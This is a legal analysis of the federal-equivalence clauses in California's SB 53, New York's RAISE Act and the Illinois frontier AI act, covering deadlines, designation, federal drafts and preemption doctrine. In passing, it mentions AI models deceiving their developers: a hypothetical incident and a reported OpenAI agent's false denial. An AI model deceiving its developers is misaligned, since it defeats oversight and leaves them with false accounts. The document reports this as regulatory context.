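The November recommendations would have California officials judge more incidents themselves, whereas the federal-equivalence clause lets a state accept a developer's compliance with a federal rule in place of compliance with the state's own rule. The clause is in section 22757.13(h) to (j) of SB 53, section 1422(8) to (10) of the RAISE Act, and section 17 of the Illinois act, where its heading is "Interoperability".

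### How the clause works

In the California version, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, the procedure has five steps:

1. Cal OES designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's rules on reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
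2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to Cal OES.
3. From then on, the developer complies with the state's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates state law.
5. If the federal standard stops being equivalent, Cal OES must revoke the designation.

None of the three acts defines "substantially equivalent", so an agency may have to decide, for example, whether a wider range of reportable incidents makes up for a later deadline. It can't object merely because the federal rule sends every report to the federal government, since all three clauses say the rule need not require reports to the state.

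The federal document doesn't have to be binding. If CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, published a recommended procedure for reporting incidents, a state could designate that guidance as an equivalent standard. Companies that chose to comply through it would then break state law if they didn't follow the procedure, even though they would face no federal penalty.

A developer needs no approval to opt in and can opt out at any time by telling the agency. But opting in can leave it with less time to report. If the federal deadline is seven days and California's is 15, a developer that has opted in and reports on the tenth day has violated SB 53, even though California's own rule would have given it five more days.

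Only some failures to meet the federal standard would bring a fine. The penalty sections list specific failures, including failing to report an incident as the state's reporting section requires, and a late federal report would probably count as that failure. If the federal standard also required developers to keep computer logs for two years, a company that deleted them early would violate state law, but no penalty clearly applies. Only large developers can be fined, as is true for the states' own duties.

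The words "to the extent" in the third step are ambiguous. They could mean that a developer is excused only from the state duties that the federal standard also covers. They could also let a developer that meets the whole federal standard claim compliance with the whole state section, including duties that have no federal counterpart. The first reading is safer, because under the second, a large gap in the federal standard would create the same gap in state law. An agency could avoid the problem by refusing to designate such a standard.

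### Differences between the states

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's power | "May" designate, by regulation | "May" designate, by regulation | "Shall" designate, on its website |
| State duties covered | Reporting section | Incident reports | Whole act |
| Deadline the federal rule has to match | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Risk mitigation | Must be a purpose of the federal standard, or assessment or detection must be | Same as California | Standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act |
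| Audits | Not required | Not required | Standard must require equivalent independent audits |
| Copy of the federal report to the state | No | Yes, at the same time | No |
| Clause in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Both California's and New York's clauses cover the incident report and the 24-hour warning of imminent danger. California's wording is broader because it covers a whole section, but that section places no other duties on developers. Neither clause covers the frontier AI framework, the transparency report, the internal-use summary or the ban on false statements. A developer that fully complied with a federal reporting rule would still have to meet all of each state's other requirements.

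The important difference between the two is that only New York would still be sent the incident reports. The New York State Senate's amendment requires a developer that relies on a federal standard to send the state its federal incident reports "concurrently with sending them to federal authorities", so New York loses no information by designating a standard. California would lose its reports, and because Cal OES's annual report covers only the incidents it has reviewed, those incidents could also be missing from the figures legislators see. Cal OES has no express power to demand a copy as a condition of designation, but it could refuse to designate a standard until the federal agency agreed to share the reports it received.

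Illinois offers developers much broader relief, but it also requires much more of the federal government. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer that meets the designated standard complies with "this Act", which on its face includes the ownership disclosure, the fee and the whistleblower rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the coverage more narrowly, as the framework, audits and incident reports. The act's wording supports the broader reading, though a court might rely on the phrase "to the extent" to narrow it. The difference matters to employees because a federal standard could meet all the conditions in section 17 without including whistleblower protections.

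The audit condition is also oddly drafted, because it requires federal audits to cover the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". Illinois's own auditors check compliance with section 10, but the duty to report incidents is in section 15. A federal programme that copied the Illinois audit exactly might therefore not meet the condition. The agency could reasonably overlook this, since the condition also requires only that federal requirements be "substantially equivalent" to the act's.

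The Illinois agency "shall" designate a federal standard, but only one that meets the conditions, and the section sets no deadline. This duty would start to matter once a federal standard plausibly qualified, because a developer could then ask a court to order a designation. In California or New York, the agency could decline to make one. Even in Illinois, a court would probably give the agency some room to decide what counts as equivalent.

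The Illinois act is less clear about when a developer loses protection. In California and New York, protection ends when the agency revokes its regulation. The Illinois agency must issue updated guidance when a standard stops qualifying, but the act provides only that protection lasts until the developer opts out. A developer could argue that it may keep relying on a federal rule that the agency has removed from its website. The better reading is that the rule is no longer designated, but the act does not state this expressly.

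### Example: a seven-day federal rule

Suppose that early in 2027 a federal agency adopts a rule requiring frontier developers to report all four kinds of critical safety incident within seven days of discovery, and to warn of imminent danger within 24 hours. The rule doesn't require audits or address how developers should reduce risk. On the morning of Monday 1 March, a developer discovers that a model has deceived it in a way that counts as a critical safety incident.

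With no designations, the developer must report to New York and Illinois by Thursday 4 March, to the federal agency by 8 March, and to California by 16 March.

The seven-day rule is stricter than California's, so Cal OES may designate it. If it does, and the developer has opted in, the developer does not have to report to California. New York is unlikely to accept seven days as substantially equivalent to 72 hours, particularly since its legislature chose a shorter deadline than California's. Illinois would also object to the deadline, and the rule fails its tests on risk mitigation and audits. The developer still has to send reports to New York and Illinois by Thursday, and avoids only one short California form, most of whose contents are already written.

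Now suppose that the federal agency classifies every incident report and accepts them only through a secure system. The rule itself remains public.

| Federal rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days, ordinary reports | May designate; developer reports only to the federal agency | Too slow; state report due in 72 hours | Too slow, no mitigation rules or audits; state report due in 72 hours |
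| Seven days, classified reports | May designate; state never sees the reports | State report due in 72 hours, without classified facts | State report due in 72 hours, without classified facts |
| 72 hours, classified reports | May designate; state never sees the reports | May designate, but the developer can't lawfully send the copy | Still fails without mitigation rules and audits |

California's clause works well for the classified version. Officials can read the rule and compare it with their own, and a developer that opts in no longer has to write an unclassified report that leaves out the main point. However, California couldn't tell whether anyone was complying. A company that never reported an incident would violate state law, but the Attorney General would find out only if a federal agency or an employee revealed it.

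The third case exposes a flaw in New York's clause. The state requires a copy of the federal report itself, so an unclassified summary wouldn't qualify, but federal law forbids the developer to send a classified report to uncleared officials. A sensible developer would file New York's ordinary report instead of opting in. The legislature could fix the clause by accepting an unclassified version of the federal report.

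### No designations so far

No state appears to have designated a federal standard. Only California could have done so during 2026, because the other two clauses take effect in January 2027. On 1 September, Morrison Foerster wrote that agencies would designate a federal standard if a suitable one appeared, and named none that any agency had recognised.

The most likely explanation is that there is no suitable federal document to designate. An agency can designate only a document with rules for reporting critical safety incidents, and Congress has not passed a general AI law that contains any. An executive order, a House draft and a Senate draft, all from 2026, have come closest.

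### The June executive order

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up the voluntary programme for testing offensive cyber capabilities that Bullock discusses. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

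The framework was ready by its August deadline, but the White House has kept it private. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Only participating companies receive details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

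Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports some of the framework's leaked contents, citing people briefed on it. They said it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the government would store a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did.

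The order classifies the benchmarking process, so only officials with the right clearance and a need to know could read it. It doesn't classify the framework, which the White House has chosen not to release but could share with California officials at any time.

No clause expressly requires a designated standard to be public, but an agency can't determine that a document's reporting rules are equivalent to its own without reading them. California and New York must also designate standards by regulation, which normally allows public comment, and nobody could comment usefully on a text they couldn't see. Enforcement would be even harder. Failure to meet the standard is a state violation, so the Attorney General would have to prove that a company had broken rules that the state, and perhaps the court, had never seen. An official with a security clearance could read the standard for the agency,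 but that wouldn't solve the problems with public comment or enforcement.

In any case, the scheme would fail on its substance. Neither the order nor the reported terms of the framework include a duty to report incidents. Testing a model's hacking ability before release may help to assess catastrophic risk, which is one of the conditions, but it can't replace a report of what the model did after release. The framework would fall further short in Illinois, which also requires equivalent audits. A state could accept the scheme only if officials added a procedure for reporting incidents and let the state read it.

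The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the order does not address a national "reporting and disclosure standard", which the administration had described as a priority six months earlier. Such a standard would be a much more natural candidate for designation than a testing programme.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft and the fullest federal proposal so far. They argue for one national law partly on the grounds that it would protect people equally. In their Bloomberg Government article *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quoted by DLA Piper (2026), they wrote that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines" and that the question was no longer whether AI would be governed.

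Large developers would have to publish frameworks, as they do in California, and hire auditors licensed by CAISI. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above normal civil-service rates. This would help build the federal expertise that opponents of state laws often assume already exists.

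Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with the three state laws, shows how close it comes to them and where it departs from them:

| | Obernolte–Trahan draft | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Warning of imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Smallest developer covered | More than $50 million in revenue | No revenue minimum |
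| Incidents without actual harm | Can qualify | Only deception of the developer |
| A model deceiving its developer | Not listed | Listed |
| Audits | Within a year of enactment, then every six months | Every year, in Illinois only |

If this proposal became law without preempting the state laws, Cal OES could make a reasonable case for designating it. The deadlines match, and the federal definition is broader where California's is weakest. Under it, for instance, the theft of model weights by a foreign intelligence service could be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

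However, the federal standard omits deception, which is a serious objection because the OpenAI agent's false denial in October might count as deception. If Cal OES decided that the standard's wider coverage of theft made up for this, and a court accepted the generous reading of "to the extent", developers that opted in could stop reporting deceptive models to anyone. Cal OES would do better to state in its regulation that the federal standard replaces the state duty only for incidents the federal standard covers.

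New York and Illinois would probably reject the draft because its 15-day deadline is five times as long as theirs. The draft is stricter than Illinois on audits. Its auditors would visit twice as often as the state's, hold a federal licence and judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, which Illinois doesn't require. But section 17 requires a standard to meet all its conditions, so stricter audits wouldn't make up for the longer deadline.

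The draft might meet Illinois's requirements if it added a 72-hour deadline and covered deception. A developer relying on it could then avoid state duties that it doesn't fully reproduce. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft has no ownership disclosure programme, and that its whistleblower section lacks the state requirements for clear notice to employees and an anonymous internal channel.

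All of this assumes that the state laws would still apply. If they didn't, developers wouldn't need an alternative way to comply with them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and that the three frontier laws would be "federalized", according to a document from Trahan's office.

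The preemption would expire after three years, but the summary gives no end date for the federal reporting duties. Developers could then face federal and state rules together, and the federal-equivalence clauses would begin to have a practical effect. Until then, state attorneys general could ask to receive the federal incident reports. That would preserve much of the information California gives up under its own clause, though it would go to the Attorney General instead of Cal OES.

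The sponsors released the draft to collect comments and had not introduced it as a bill when the Institute for Law & AI reviewed it. To become law in this Congress, it must pass both chambers by early January, or the sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress.

### The Senate draft

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different kind of law, one that would override state AI laws. It would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes these terms, relaying reporting by Reuters. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed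 about who should test the models.

This would be far stricter than any of the state laws, none of which lets officials stop a release. Yet a state might be unable to designate it, because the clauses require a federal standard to have equivalent rules on incident reporting, and the published accounts mention none. If the final text left them out, Cal OES could not accept the law as a substitute for a 15-day report, however strict the rest of it was. California's clause was written to replace one reporting duty with another and does not provide for a federal system that prevents incidents in other ways.

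Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee later published her own plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Senate still has no agreed text for a state to compare with its own law.

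### Federal definitions in California

SB 53 also draws on federal law through the California Department of Technology's annual recommendations on who the act should cover. The department must take account of similar thresholds in federal law, regulations and guidance. It must also align its recommendations with a definition adopted in a federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with the act's purposes.

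If Congress enacted the Obernolte–Trahan draft's $50 million revenue minimum for frontier developers, for example, the department would have to consider recommending the same minimum for California. It could reasonably decline to recommend it, because a company with no revenue can still train a dangerous model and SB 53 deliberately gives small developers some duties. The department would have a weaker case for rejecting a higher federal computing threshold if evidence showed that models trained with just over 10^26 operations were no longer especially capable.

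The provision could bring the laws closer together in a way the equivalence clause can't, because a new definition would change every duty in the act. But the department can only recommend one. Although it may have to consider a definition from an executive order, such as "covered frontier model", the stronger duty to align with definitions in statutes or regulations wouldn't apply.

### What Newsom and the companies wanted

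Governor Newsom seems to have understood that the clause would not be enough to align state and federal rules. In his message on signing SB 53, he wrote that if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective as California's, the state would need to take further action to align the two and spare businesses duplicate or conflicting rules. In California, designation covers only incident reports, so aligning the other requirements would take a new state law or preemption by Congress.

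OpenAI had asked for much more in its August 2025 letter to Newsom, which proposed that California treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 accepts neither as compliance. A private testing agreement isn't a "law, regulation, or guidance document", so OpenAI's work with CAISI doesn't count, and the clause doesn't mention foreign rules. OpenAI still welcomed the signed law as a path towards harmonisation with the federal government.

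Anthropic also preferred federal regulation to a patchwork of state laws, but when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had reached a consensus. Both companies could support a state law that deferred to a good federal standard. They differed on how much a state should require before deferring, since an agreement to let federal experts test a model commits a company to much less than a public rule with penalties does.

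### A broader model: Illinois's SB 3444

An unsuccessful Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, offers an example of a clause closer to OpenAI's proposal. A developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" that it hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before release. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from specified causes.

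A developer with a broadly similar safety protocol could meet these conditions in either of two other ways. It could agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with codes of practice. Or it could sign an agreement to give a federal agency access to its models, help the agency evaluate them and let the government release information about the evaluations of models already on the market. The developer would then certify to the Attorney General that the agreement met the bill's terms, and no state official would have to decide whether the federal arrangement was equivalent.

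Two more provisions would have reduced Illinois's role. One would have let developers comply by following another state's substantially similar law, which none of the three enacted laws allows. Under the other, the whole act would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers.

The bill would have come much closer to uniformity than the enacted clauses do, because a developer could have met its conditions with one federal agreement, and officials in California and Illinois could not have overruled the federal government's choice.

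The bill required a federal evaluation but not a good result, so a developer could have qualified even if the evaluators found that its model was dangerous. "Overlapping" is also a far weaker test than "equivalent", and a federal rule requiring only a one-page annual statement might have ended the state law. Developers would also have benefited more, because the bill would have protected them from liability for mass casualties as well as sparing them duplicate filings.

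The June executive order's scheme might not have qualified even under SB 3444, which required an agreement that let the government release information about its evaluations. The order makes government access subject to nondisclosure requirements, and its benchmarks are classified. An agreement with CAISI could have fit better if its terms allowed publication.

### How much uniformity the clauses provide

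A developer could use one federal reporting rule in all three states, but the rule would have to meet a demanding set of conditions. The safest version would:

- require a report within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe that an incident had occurred;
- cover all four kinds of critical safety incident, and small developers as well as large ones;
- belong to a wider federal standard that reduces catastrophic risk about as well as the Illinois act does and requires equivalent audits;
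- leave reports unclassified, or at least let New York have a copy.

Cal OES and New York's office would also have to designate the federal standard, which state law allows but does not require. The developer would then write one report, send it to the federal agency and send a copy to New York. Having only one report to write would help during an emergency, when the people who understand what happened should be dealing with the incident. This arrangement would also remove the clearest conflict between the laws, which is over deadlines.

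Most of the states' other rules would still apply. A developer can satisfy many of them with one set of documents, but only because New York and Illinois copied California. The federal-equivalence clauses add little to that.

Federal-equivalence clauses barely address the other complaint about uniformity, that one state makes rules for the whole country, because state agencies still choose which federal rules qualify. Federal rules would have to match New York's deadline and Illinois's audits to provide the full benefit, so the strictest state on each point would in effect set the minimum for a national standard.

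Supporters can fairly reply that a state would be foolish to replace a working rule with a weaker one, and that developers lose nothing by having the option. Morrison Foerster also sees a practical advantage in letting a state recognise a federal standard without amending its law, which could save a year or more of legislative work. This is a good argument for having the clauses, but it doesn't show that they make the rules uniform. In their first year, the clauses have not excused any developer from filing a report.

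## Whether the clauses help the laws survive a preemption challenge

Federal-equivalence clauses and the other exceptions excuse developers from some state duties. A court could strike those duties down if the Constitution or a federal law forbids states from regulating catastrophic AI risk. No court appears to have ruled on this for SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act. The Supreme Court's older cases suggest that the clauses would help the laws survive disputes over secrets and duplicate reports. The clauses would do little against a federal statute that left states no room to regulate the subject, but Congress hasn't passed one.

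### Why a challenger needs a federal law

The Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties superior to state law. According to FindLaw's summary of *Arizona v. United States* (2012), Congress can preempt state law expressly through a provision in a statute. State law is also preempted where Congress has reserved a field for federal regulation alone, or where it conflicts with federal law, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.

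In each case, only a federal law can preempt the state law. The Supreme Court stressed this in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), a case about state prosecutions of immigrant workers for identity theft. It held that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the preferences of federal officials.

The lack of a federal statute preempting state AI laws is a serious difficulty for anyone challenging the frontier laws now. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the administration has spent the past year trying to override state AI laws without one, through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, has argued throughout that the administration has no power to preempt state law on its own. Executive Order 14365 is consistent with his view,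 since it tells officials to challenge state laws in court but doesn't itself cancel any.

The agency statement came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which asked for comments on it in July. The commission treats laws such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with a federal system of regulation. Courts need not accept an agency's opinion on preemption. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's published view that its labelling rules preempted lawsuits by injured patients.

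The FTC's theory also fits the frontier laws badly. The commission enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, and the executive order directed it to address state laws that make models alter truthful answers. The frontier laws don't regulate a model's answers, and they forbid developers to mislead people about risk.

Frazier's version of the authority claim relies on the Constitution itself, so it doesn't need a statute. The Constitution prohibits states from certain acts, such as making treaties and coining money, but regulating a dangerous product isn't among them. A court would have to infer a new prohibition from the scale of the possible disaster, which the Supreme Court has never done.

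### If Congress preempts the laws expressly

Congress has expressly preempted state law in other industries. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the example of airline deregulation, in which Congress barred states from regulating prices, routes and services. Another is the Clean Air Act, which restricts state regulation of emissions. Under that act, California may ask for permission to set its own standards for new cars, and a federal agency decides whether they qualify. Under the federal-equivalence clauses, a state agency instead decides whether a federal standard qualifies, but Congress can take that decision away from the state.

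Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. They have since introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the three state laws, though the word "new" might exempt duties that states had already imposed.

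On 19 November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal bill. Someone would have to decide whether a state law is more protective if it sets a shorter deadline but covers fewer kinds of incident.

If Congress expressly preempted state law, any remaining effect of the equivalence clauses would depend on the statute's exact words. Congress might ban state reporting duties "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, a phrase used in a federal law on medical devices. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that this phrase did not stop a state from awarding damages for breach of a state duty that matched a federal requirement. Under such a ban, California could probably still penalise a developer that broke a designated federal rule, because it would be enforcing the same requirement. It could not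 do so if Congress banned every state duty to report AI incidents.

### If Congress takes over the field

Congress can exclude the states entirely from regulating a safety question, as it did with nuclear power. Tarlock, in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, explains that the Atomic Energy Act gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission exclusive control over nuclear safety. Reilly, in a later article in the *Indiana Law Journal*, describes the federal field as the safety of building, licensing and operating plants. California's legislature stopped the approval of new nuclear plants until a state commission found that there was a way to dispose of their waste. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this moratorium because it accepted that California was worried about the cost of plants with nowhere to put their waste. The moratorium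 would have failed if California had justified it on safety grounds.

The states lost control of nuclear safety because of a federal statute. The danger of an accident was not enough by itself, which counts against the claim that catastrophic AI risk is already a matter for the federal government alone. But the case would become a problem for the states if Congress passed a similar statute for frontier AI. California could hardly defend SB 53 as an economic measure, because the Legislature justified it in SB 53's findings by citing biological attacks, hacking and loss of control.

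None of the clauses would protect the state laws from preemption if Congress had occupied the field. In *Arizona v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for breaking federal rules on the registration of immigrants, holding that states may not add even complementary rules in a field Congress has occupied. Even a state law that copied the federal one word for word would fail, so letting developers follow the federal standard wouldn't help.

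Opponents of the state laws could get more support from *Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956), which directly concerned national security. Pennsylvania's highest court had overturned a Communist organiser's conviction under the state's sedition law. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision, partly because the federal interest in sedition was dominant. But it also relied on three federal statutes against subversion that, in its view, left no room for state prosecutions. No comparable set of federal statutes covers AI. Export controls and secrecy laws govern only parts of a developer's business, and the testing scheme in the June 2026 executive order is voluntary.

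### Conflicts over secrets and duplicate reports

The redaction clause lets developers remove whatever they must "to comply with any federal or state law". This prevents the most obvious conflict with federal law, in which a state would order a company to publish classified information.

The clause doesn't cover incident reports and internal-use summaries, so a developer with classified material would have to rely on the Supremacy Clause. It probably wouldn't have to ask a federal agency to declassify the material first. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), patients argued that makers of generic drugs could have asked the Food and Drug Administration to help them strengthen their warning labels. The Supreme Court held that, for preemption purposes, a company can't comply with state law if doing so depends on a federal agency's permission. That reasoning applies to secrecy required by federal law,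 but a promise of secrecy in an ordinary federal contract is a much weaker basis for a preemption claim in New York and Illinois.

Equivalence clauses matter more to the argument that a state law is an obstacle to federal policy. Morrison Foerster suggests that they "may offer a safety valve", making a court less likely to find that a future federal law impliedly preempts the state laws. If a developer could satisfy a state law by filing a federal report, it would struggle to show that the state law obstructed the federal system.

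In February 2026, the professional services firm KPMG wrote in *State AI Safety Laws* that it was "unclear" whether the option to defer to federal rules would reduce some or all of the risk of a challenge under Executive Order 14365.

The two firms discuss different risks, and both assessments are reasonable. KPMG was writing about lawsuits that the administration might bring before Congress had acted. A state can't answer such a suit by pointing to an equivalent federal standard if none exists. Morrison Foerster was writing about a later stage, when Congress has regulated frontier AI without a preemption clause. Even then, a court would look at the duties in force, and developers would still have to file both reports until a state designated the federal standard.

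In California and New York, the clauses also cover only incident reporting, so they wouldn't help the state defend its rules on frameworks or transparency reports. Morrison Foerster notes that the California, New York and Illinois laws all leave state officials broad discretion over which federal standards qualify. A challenger would cite that discretion to argue that Congress can't have meant a national system to depend on the consent of state agencies.

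Some federal policies might conflict with the clauses themselves. Suppose Congress set up a voluntary, confidential reporting scheme because it believed companies would be more candid if they faced no penalties. A state fine for failing to report would undermine that choice. *Arizona* is a close comparison. Congress had decided to penalise employers instead of unauthorised immigrants who looked for work. Arizona made looking for work a crime for those immigrants, and the Supreme Court found this an obstacle to the federal system, according to Justia's summary of *Arizona v. United States* (2012). Designating the voluntary AI scheme as a federal equivalent wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer that opted in would violate state law whenever it failed to meet the scheme's standards.

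Morrison Foerster also thinks the clauses might influence whether Congress expressly preempts state laws. There is little sign of this so far. Obernolte and Trahan's draft included express preemption even though all three states had enacted equivalence clauses or were about to when it came out.

### When breaking a federal rule breaks state law

Under all three laws, a developer that opts for a designated federal standard and then fails to meet it violates state law. This gives the developer's choice some legal force, but it also invites the objection that states should not punish people for breaking federal rules.

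The strongest precedent for that objection is *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). Patients injured by bone screws sued under state law, claiming that a consultant had lied to the Food and Drug Administration to get the screws onto the market. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the claim. It reasoned that a company's dealings with its federal regulator are a federal matter, and that the agency had its own powers to punish fraud and needed freedom to decide how to use them. In *Arizona*, the Court similarly objected that the state could prosecute registration offences even where federal officials thought prosecution unwise.

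The same thing could happen with AI. A developer might send a federal agency an incident report three days late because its engineers were helping the agency contain an attack. If the agency excused the delay but California's Attorney General sued for $1 million, the federal government could fairly complain that California was second-guessing the agency's judgment.

California would rely on *Medtronic*, in which a pacemaker's manufacturer owed patients a duty of care under state law, whatever federal rules required. In *Buckman*, the patients' claims depended entirely on federal rules about what companies must tell the FDA. California law imposes its own duty to report incidents. That duty existed before any federal rule and protects the state's residents, so most of the state's enforcement would look more like *Medtronic*.

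The developer's choice of the federal standard would also help answer the objection, but not completely, because *Buckman* protects the federal agency's control over its own rules, and the agency never agreed to the arrangement. The objection is much weaker if the federal document is only guidance, because California would then have no federal penalties to interfere with. The state would be borrowing a federal text for its own law, as states often do.

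Even if a court struck down California's rule on federal failures, the state would lose very little. A developer counts as complying with the state's reporting section only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. If it doesn't, California's own 15-day deadline should apply again. The table shows the effect on a developer that has opted for a federal seven-day rule:

| Day of report | Federal rule | California's own deadline | State violation now | State violation if a court struck down the rule on federal failures |
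|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | Met | Met | No | No |
| Day 10 | Missed | Met | Yes | No |
| Day 20 | Missed | Missed | Yes | Yes |

California would lose only the cases where the federal rule is stricter than its own. SB 53's severability clause, section 5(a), provides that the rest of the act stays in force if a court strikes down one part.

California would find it harder to punish a false report. If a developer lied in a report that went only to a federal agency, a state penalty for the lie would closely resemble the claim in *Buckman*. New York would have a stronger case because developers must send the state a copy of the federal report, so a developer that sent a false copy would have deceived the state as well.

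### Foreign policy

The Supreme Court has struck down several state laws that interfered with foreign policy, including a California disclosure law in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). To help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims, the law required insurers doing business in California to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The President had negotiated agreements with Germany, Austria and France that favoured a voluntary process, and the Court held, by five votes to four, that the law interfered with that policy.

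Massachusetts passed another of these laws, which restricted state purchases from companies that did business with Burma. Three months later, Congress passed milder sanctions and gave the President discretion over them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the state law was preempted because it undermined that discretion, even though Massachusetts and Congress both wanted to pressure Burma's government.

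*Garamendi* is the more worrying case for California because it shows that a law requiring only disclosure can interfere with foreign policy. But the insurance law in that case dealt with a subject on which the President had made specific agreements with foreign governments, and the Court later described such cases as a narrow category in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The frontier laws don't single out any country, and a general aim of staying ahead of China is not an agreement of that kind.

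The Court has occasionally gone further, as in *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), when it struck down an Oregon inheritance law even though the federal government had said the law did little harm to foreign relations. Oregon's judges had been using the law to criticise Communist governments. A state official reading a company's safety report has no comparable reason to criticise a foreign state.

A future agreement could change this. Suppose the United States and China agreed to exchange test results on dangerous models and keep them secret. If a state then required an American developer to publish those results, the dispute would closely resemble *Garamendi*. The redaction clause would help the state law survive, because the developer could withhold the results on national-security grounds and the law would no longer obstruct the agreement.

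New York's law is slightly more vulnerable because it lets the state's office pass reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. If the office sent a summary of an unreleased model's abilities to a foreign government against federal wishes, the federal government would have a strong case for stopping the transfer, though not for striking down the duty to file the summary.

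### The federal government's own immunity

States can't regulate the federal government directly, and they can't treat it or its contractors worse than others. The Supreme Court applied the second rule in *United States v. Washington* (2022), unanimously striking down a state law that made it easier for workers at one federal nuclear site to claim compensation. The law covered only the federal contractors' workers there, so the government bore costs that other employers didn't.

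The frontier laws avoid this problem by applying to developers regardless of who their customers are. California favors federal contractors over other companies, because section 5(d) can release them from duties.

A neutral reporting duty can be lawful even when it affects the military. North Dakota required out-of-state liquor suppliers to label bottles bound for military bases and to report their monthly shipments. Some suppliers responded by refusing to deliver or raising their prices. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld both rules, which applied to the suppliers and not to the government. An AI developer that sells to the Pentagon would therefore need to show more than extra cost or inconvenience to claim immunity. The exclusion for lawful federal activity removes the cases where the developer's claim would be strongest, those in which the state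 is in effect asking what the government is doing with the model.

### The telephone-records cases

The closest precedent for a state demanding information that touches on intelligence secrets is from 2006. That May, *USA Today* reported that telephone companies had given the National Security Agency (NSA) records of millions of Americans' calls. Officials in several states then asked the companies whether the report was true. New Jersey's Attorney General sent subpoenas, and Maine's utility regulator ordered Verizon to confirm under oath that its public statements about the matter were accurate.

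The federal government sued officials in New Jersey, Missouri, Maine, Connecticut and Vermont to stop the inquiries. It argued that the inquiries intruded on federal control of intelligence and that the companies couldn't answer without revealing secrets. A federal judge in Maine temporarily blocked that state's inquiry.

The suits then went to Judge Vaughn Walker in San Francisco, who in July 2007 refused to stop the inquiries outright. He did not accept that federal power over national security barred the states from the whole subject, but he did not decide how much the companies could withhold as state secrets.

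Congress settled the matter a year later with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Amendments Act of 2008, which barred states from investigating a communications provider's alleged assistance to an intelligence agency, requiring disclosures about it, or punishing the provider for it. The ban also covered inquiries already under way. Walker applied it in 2009 and ruled for the federal government.

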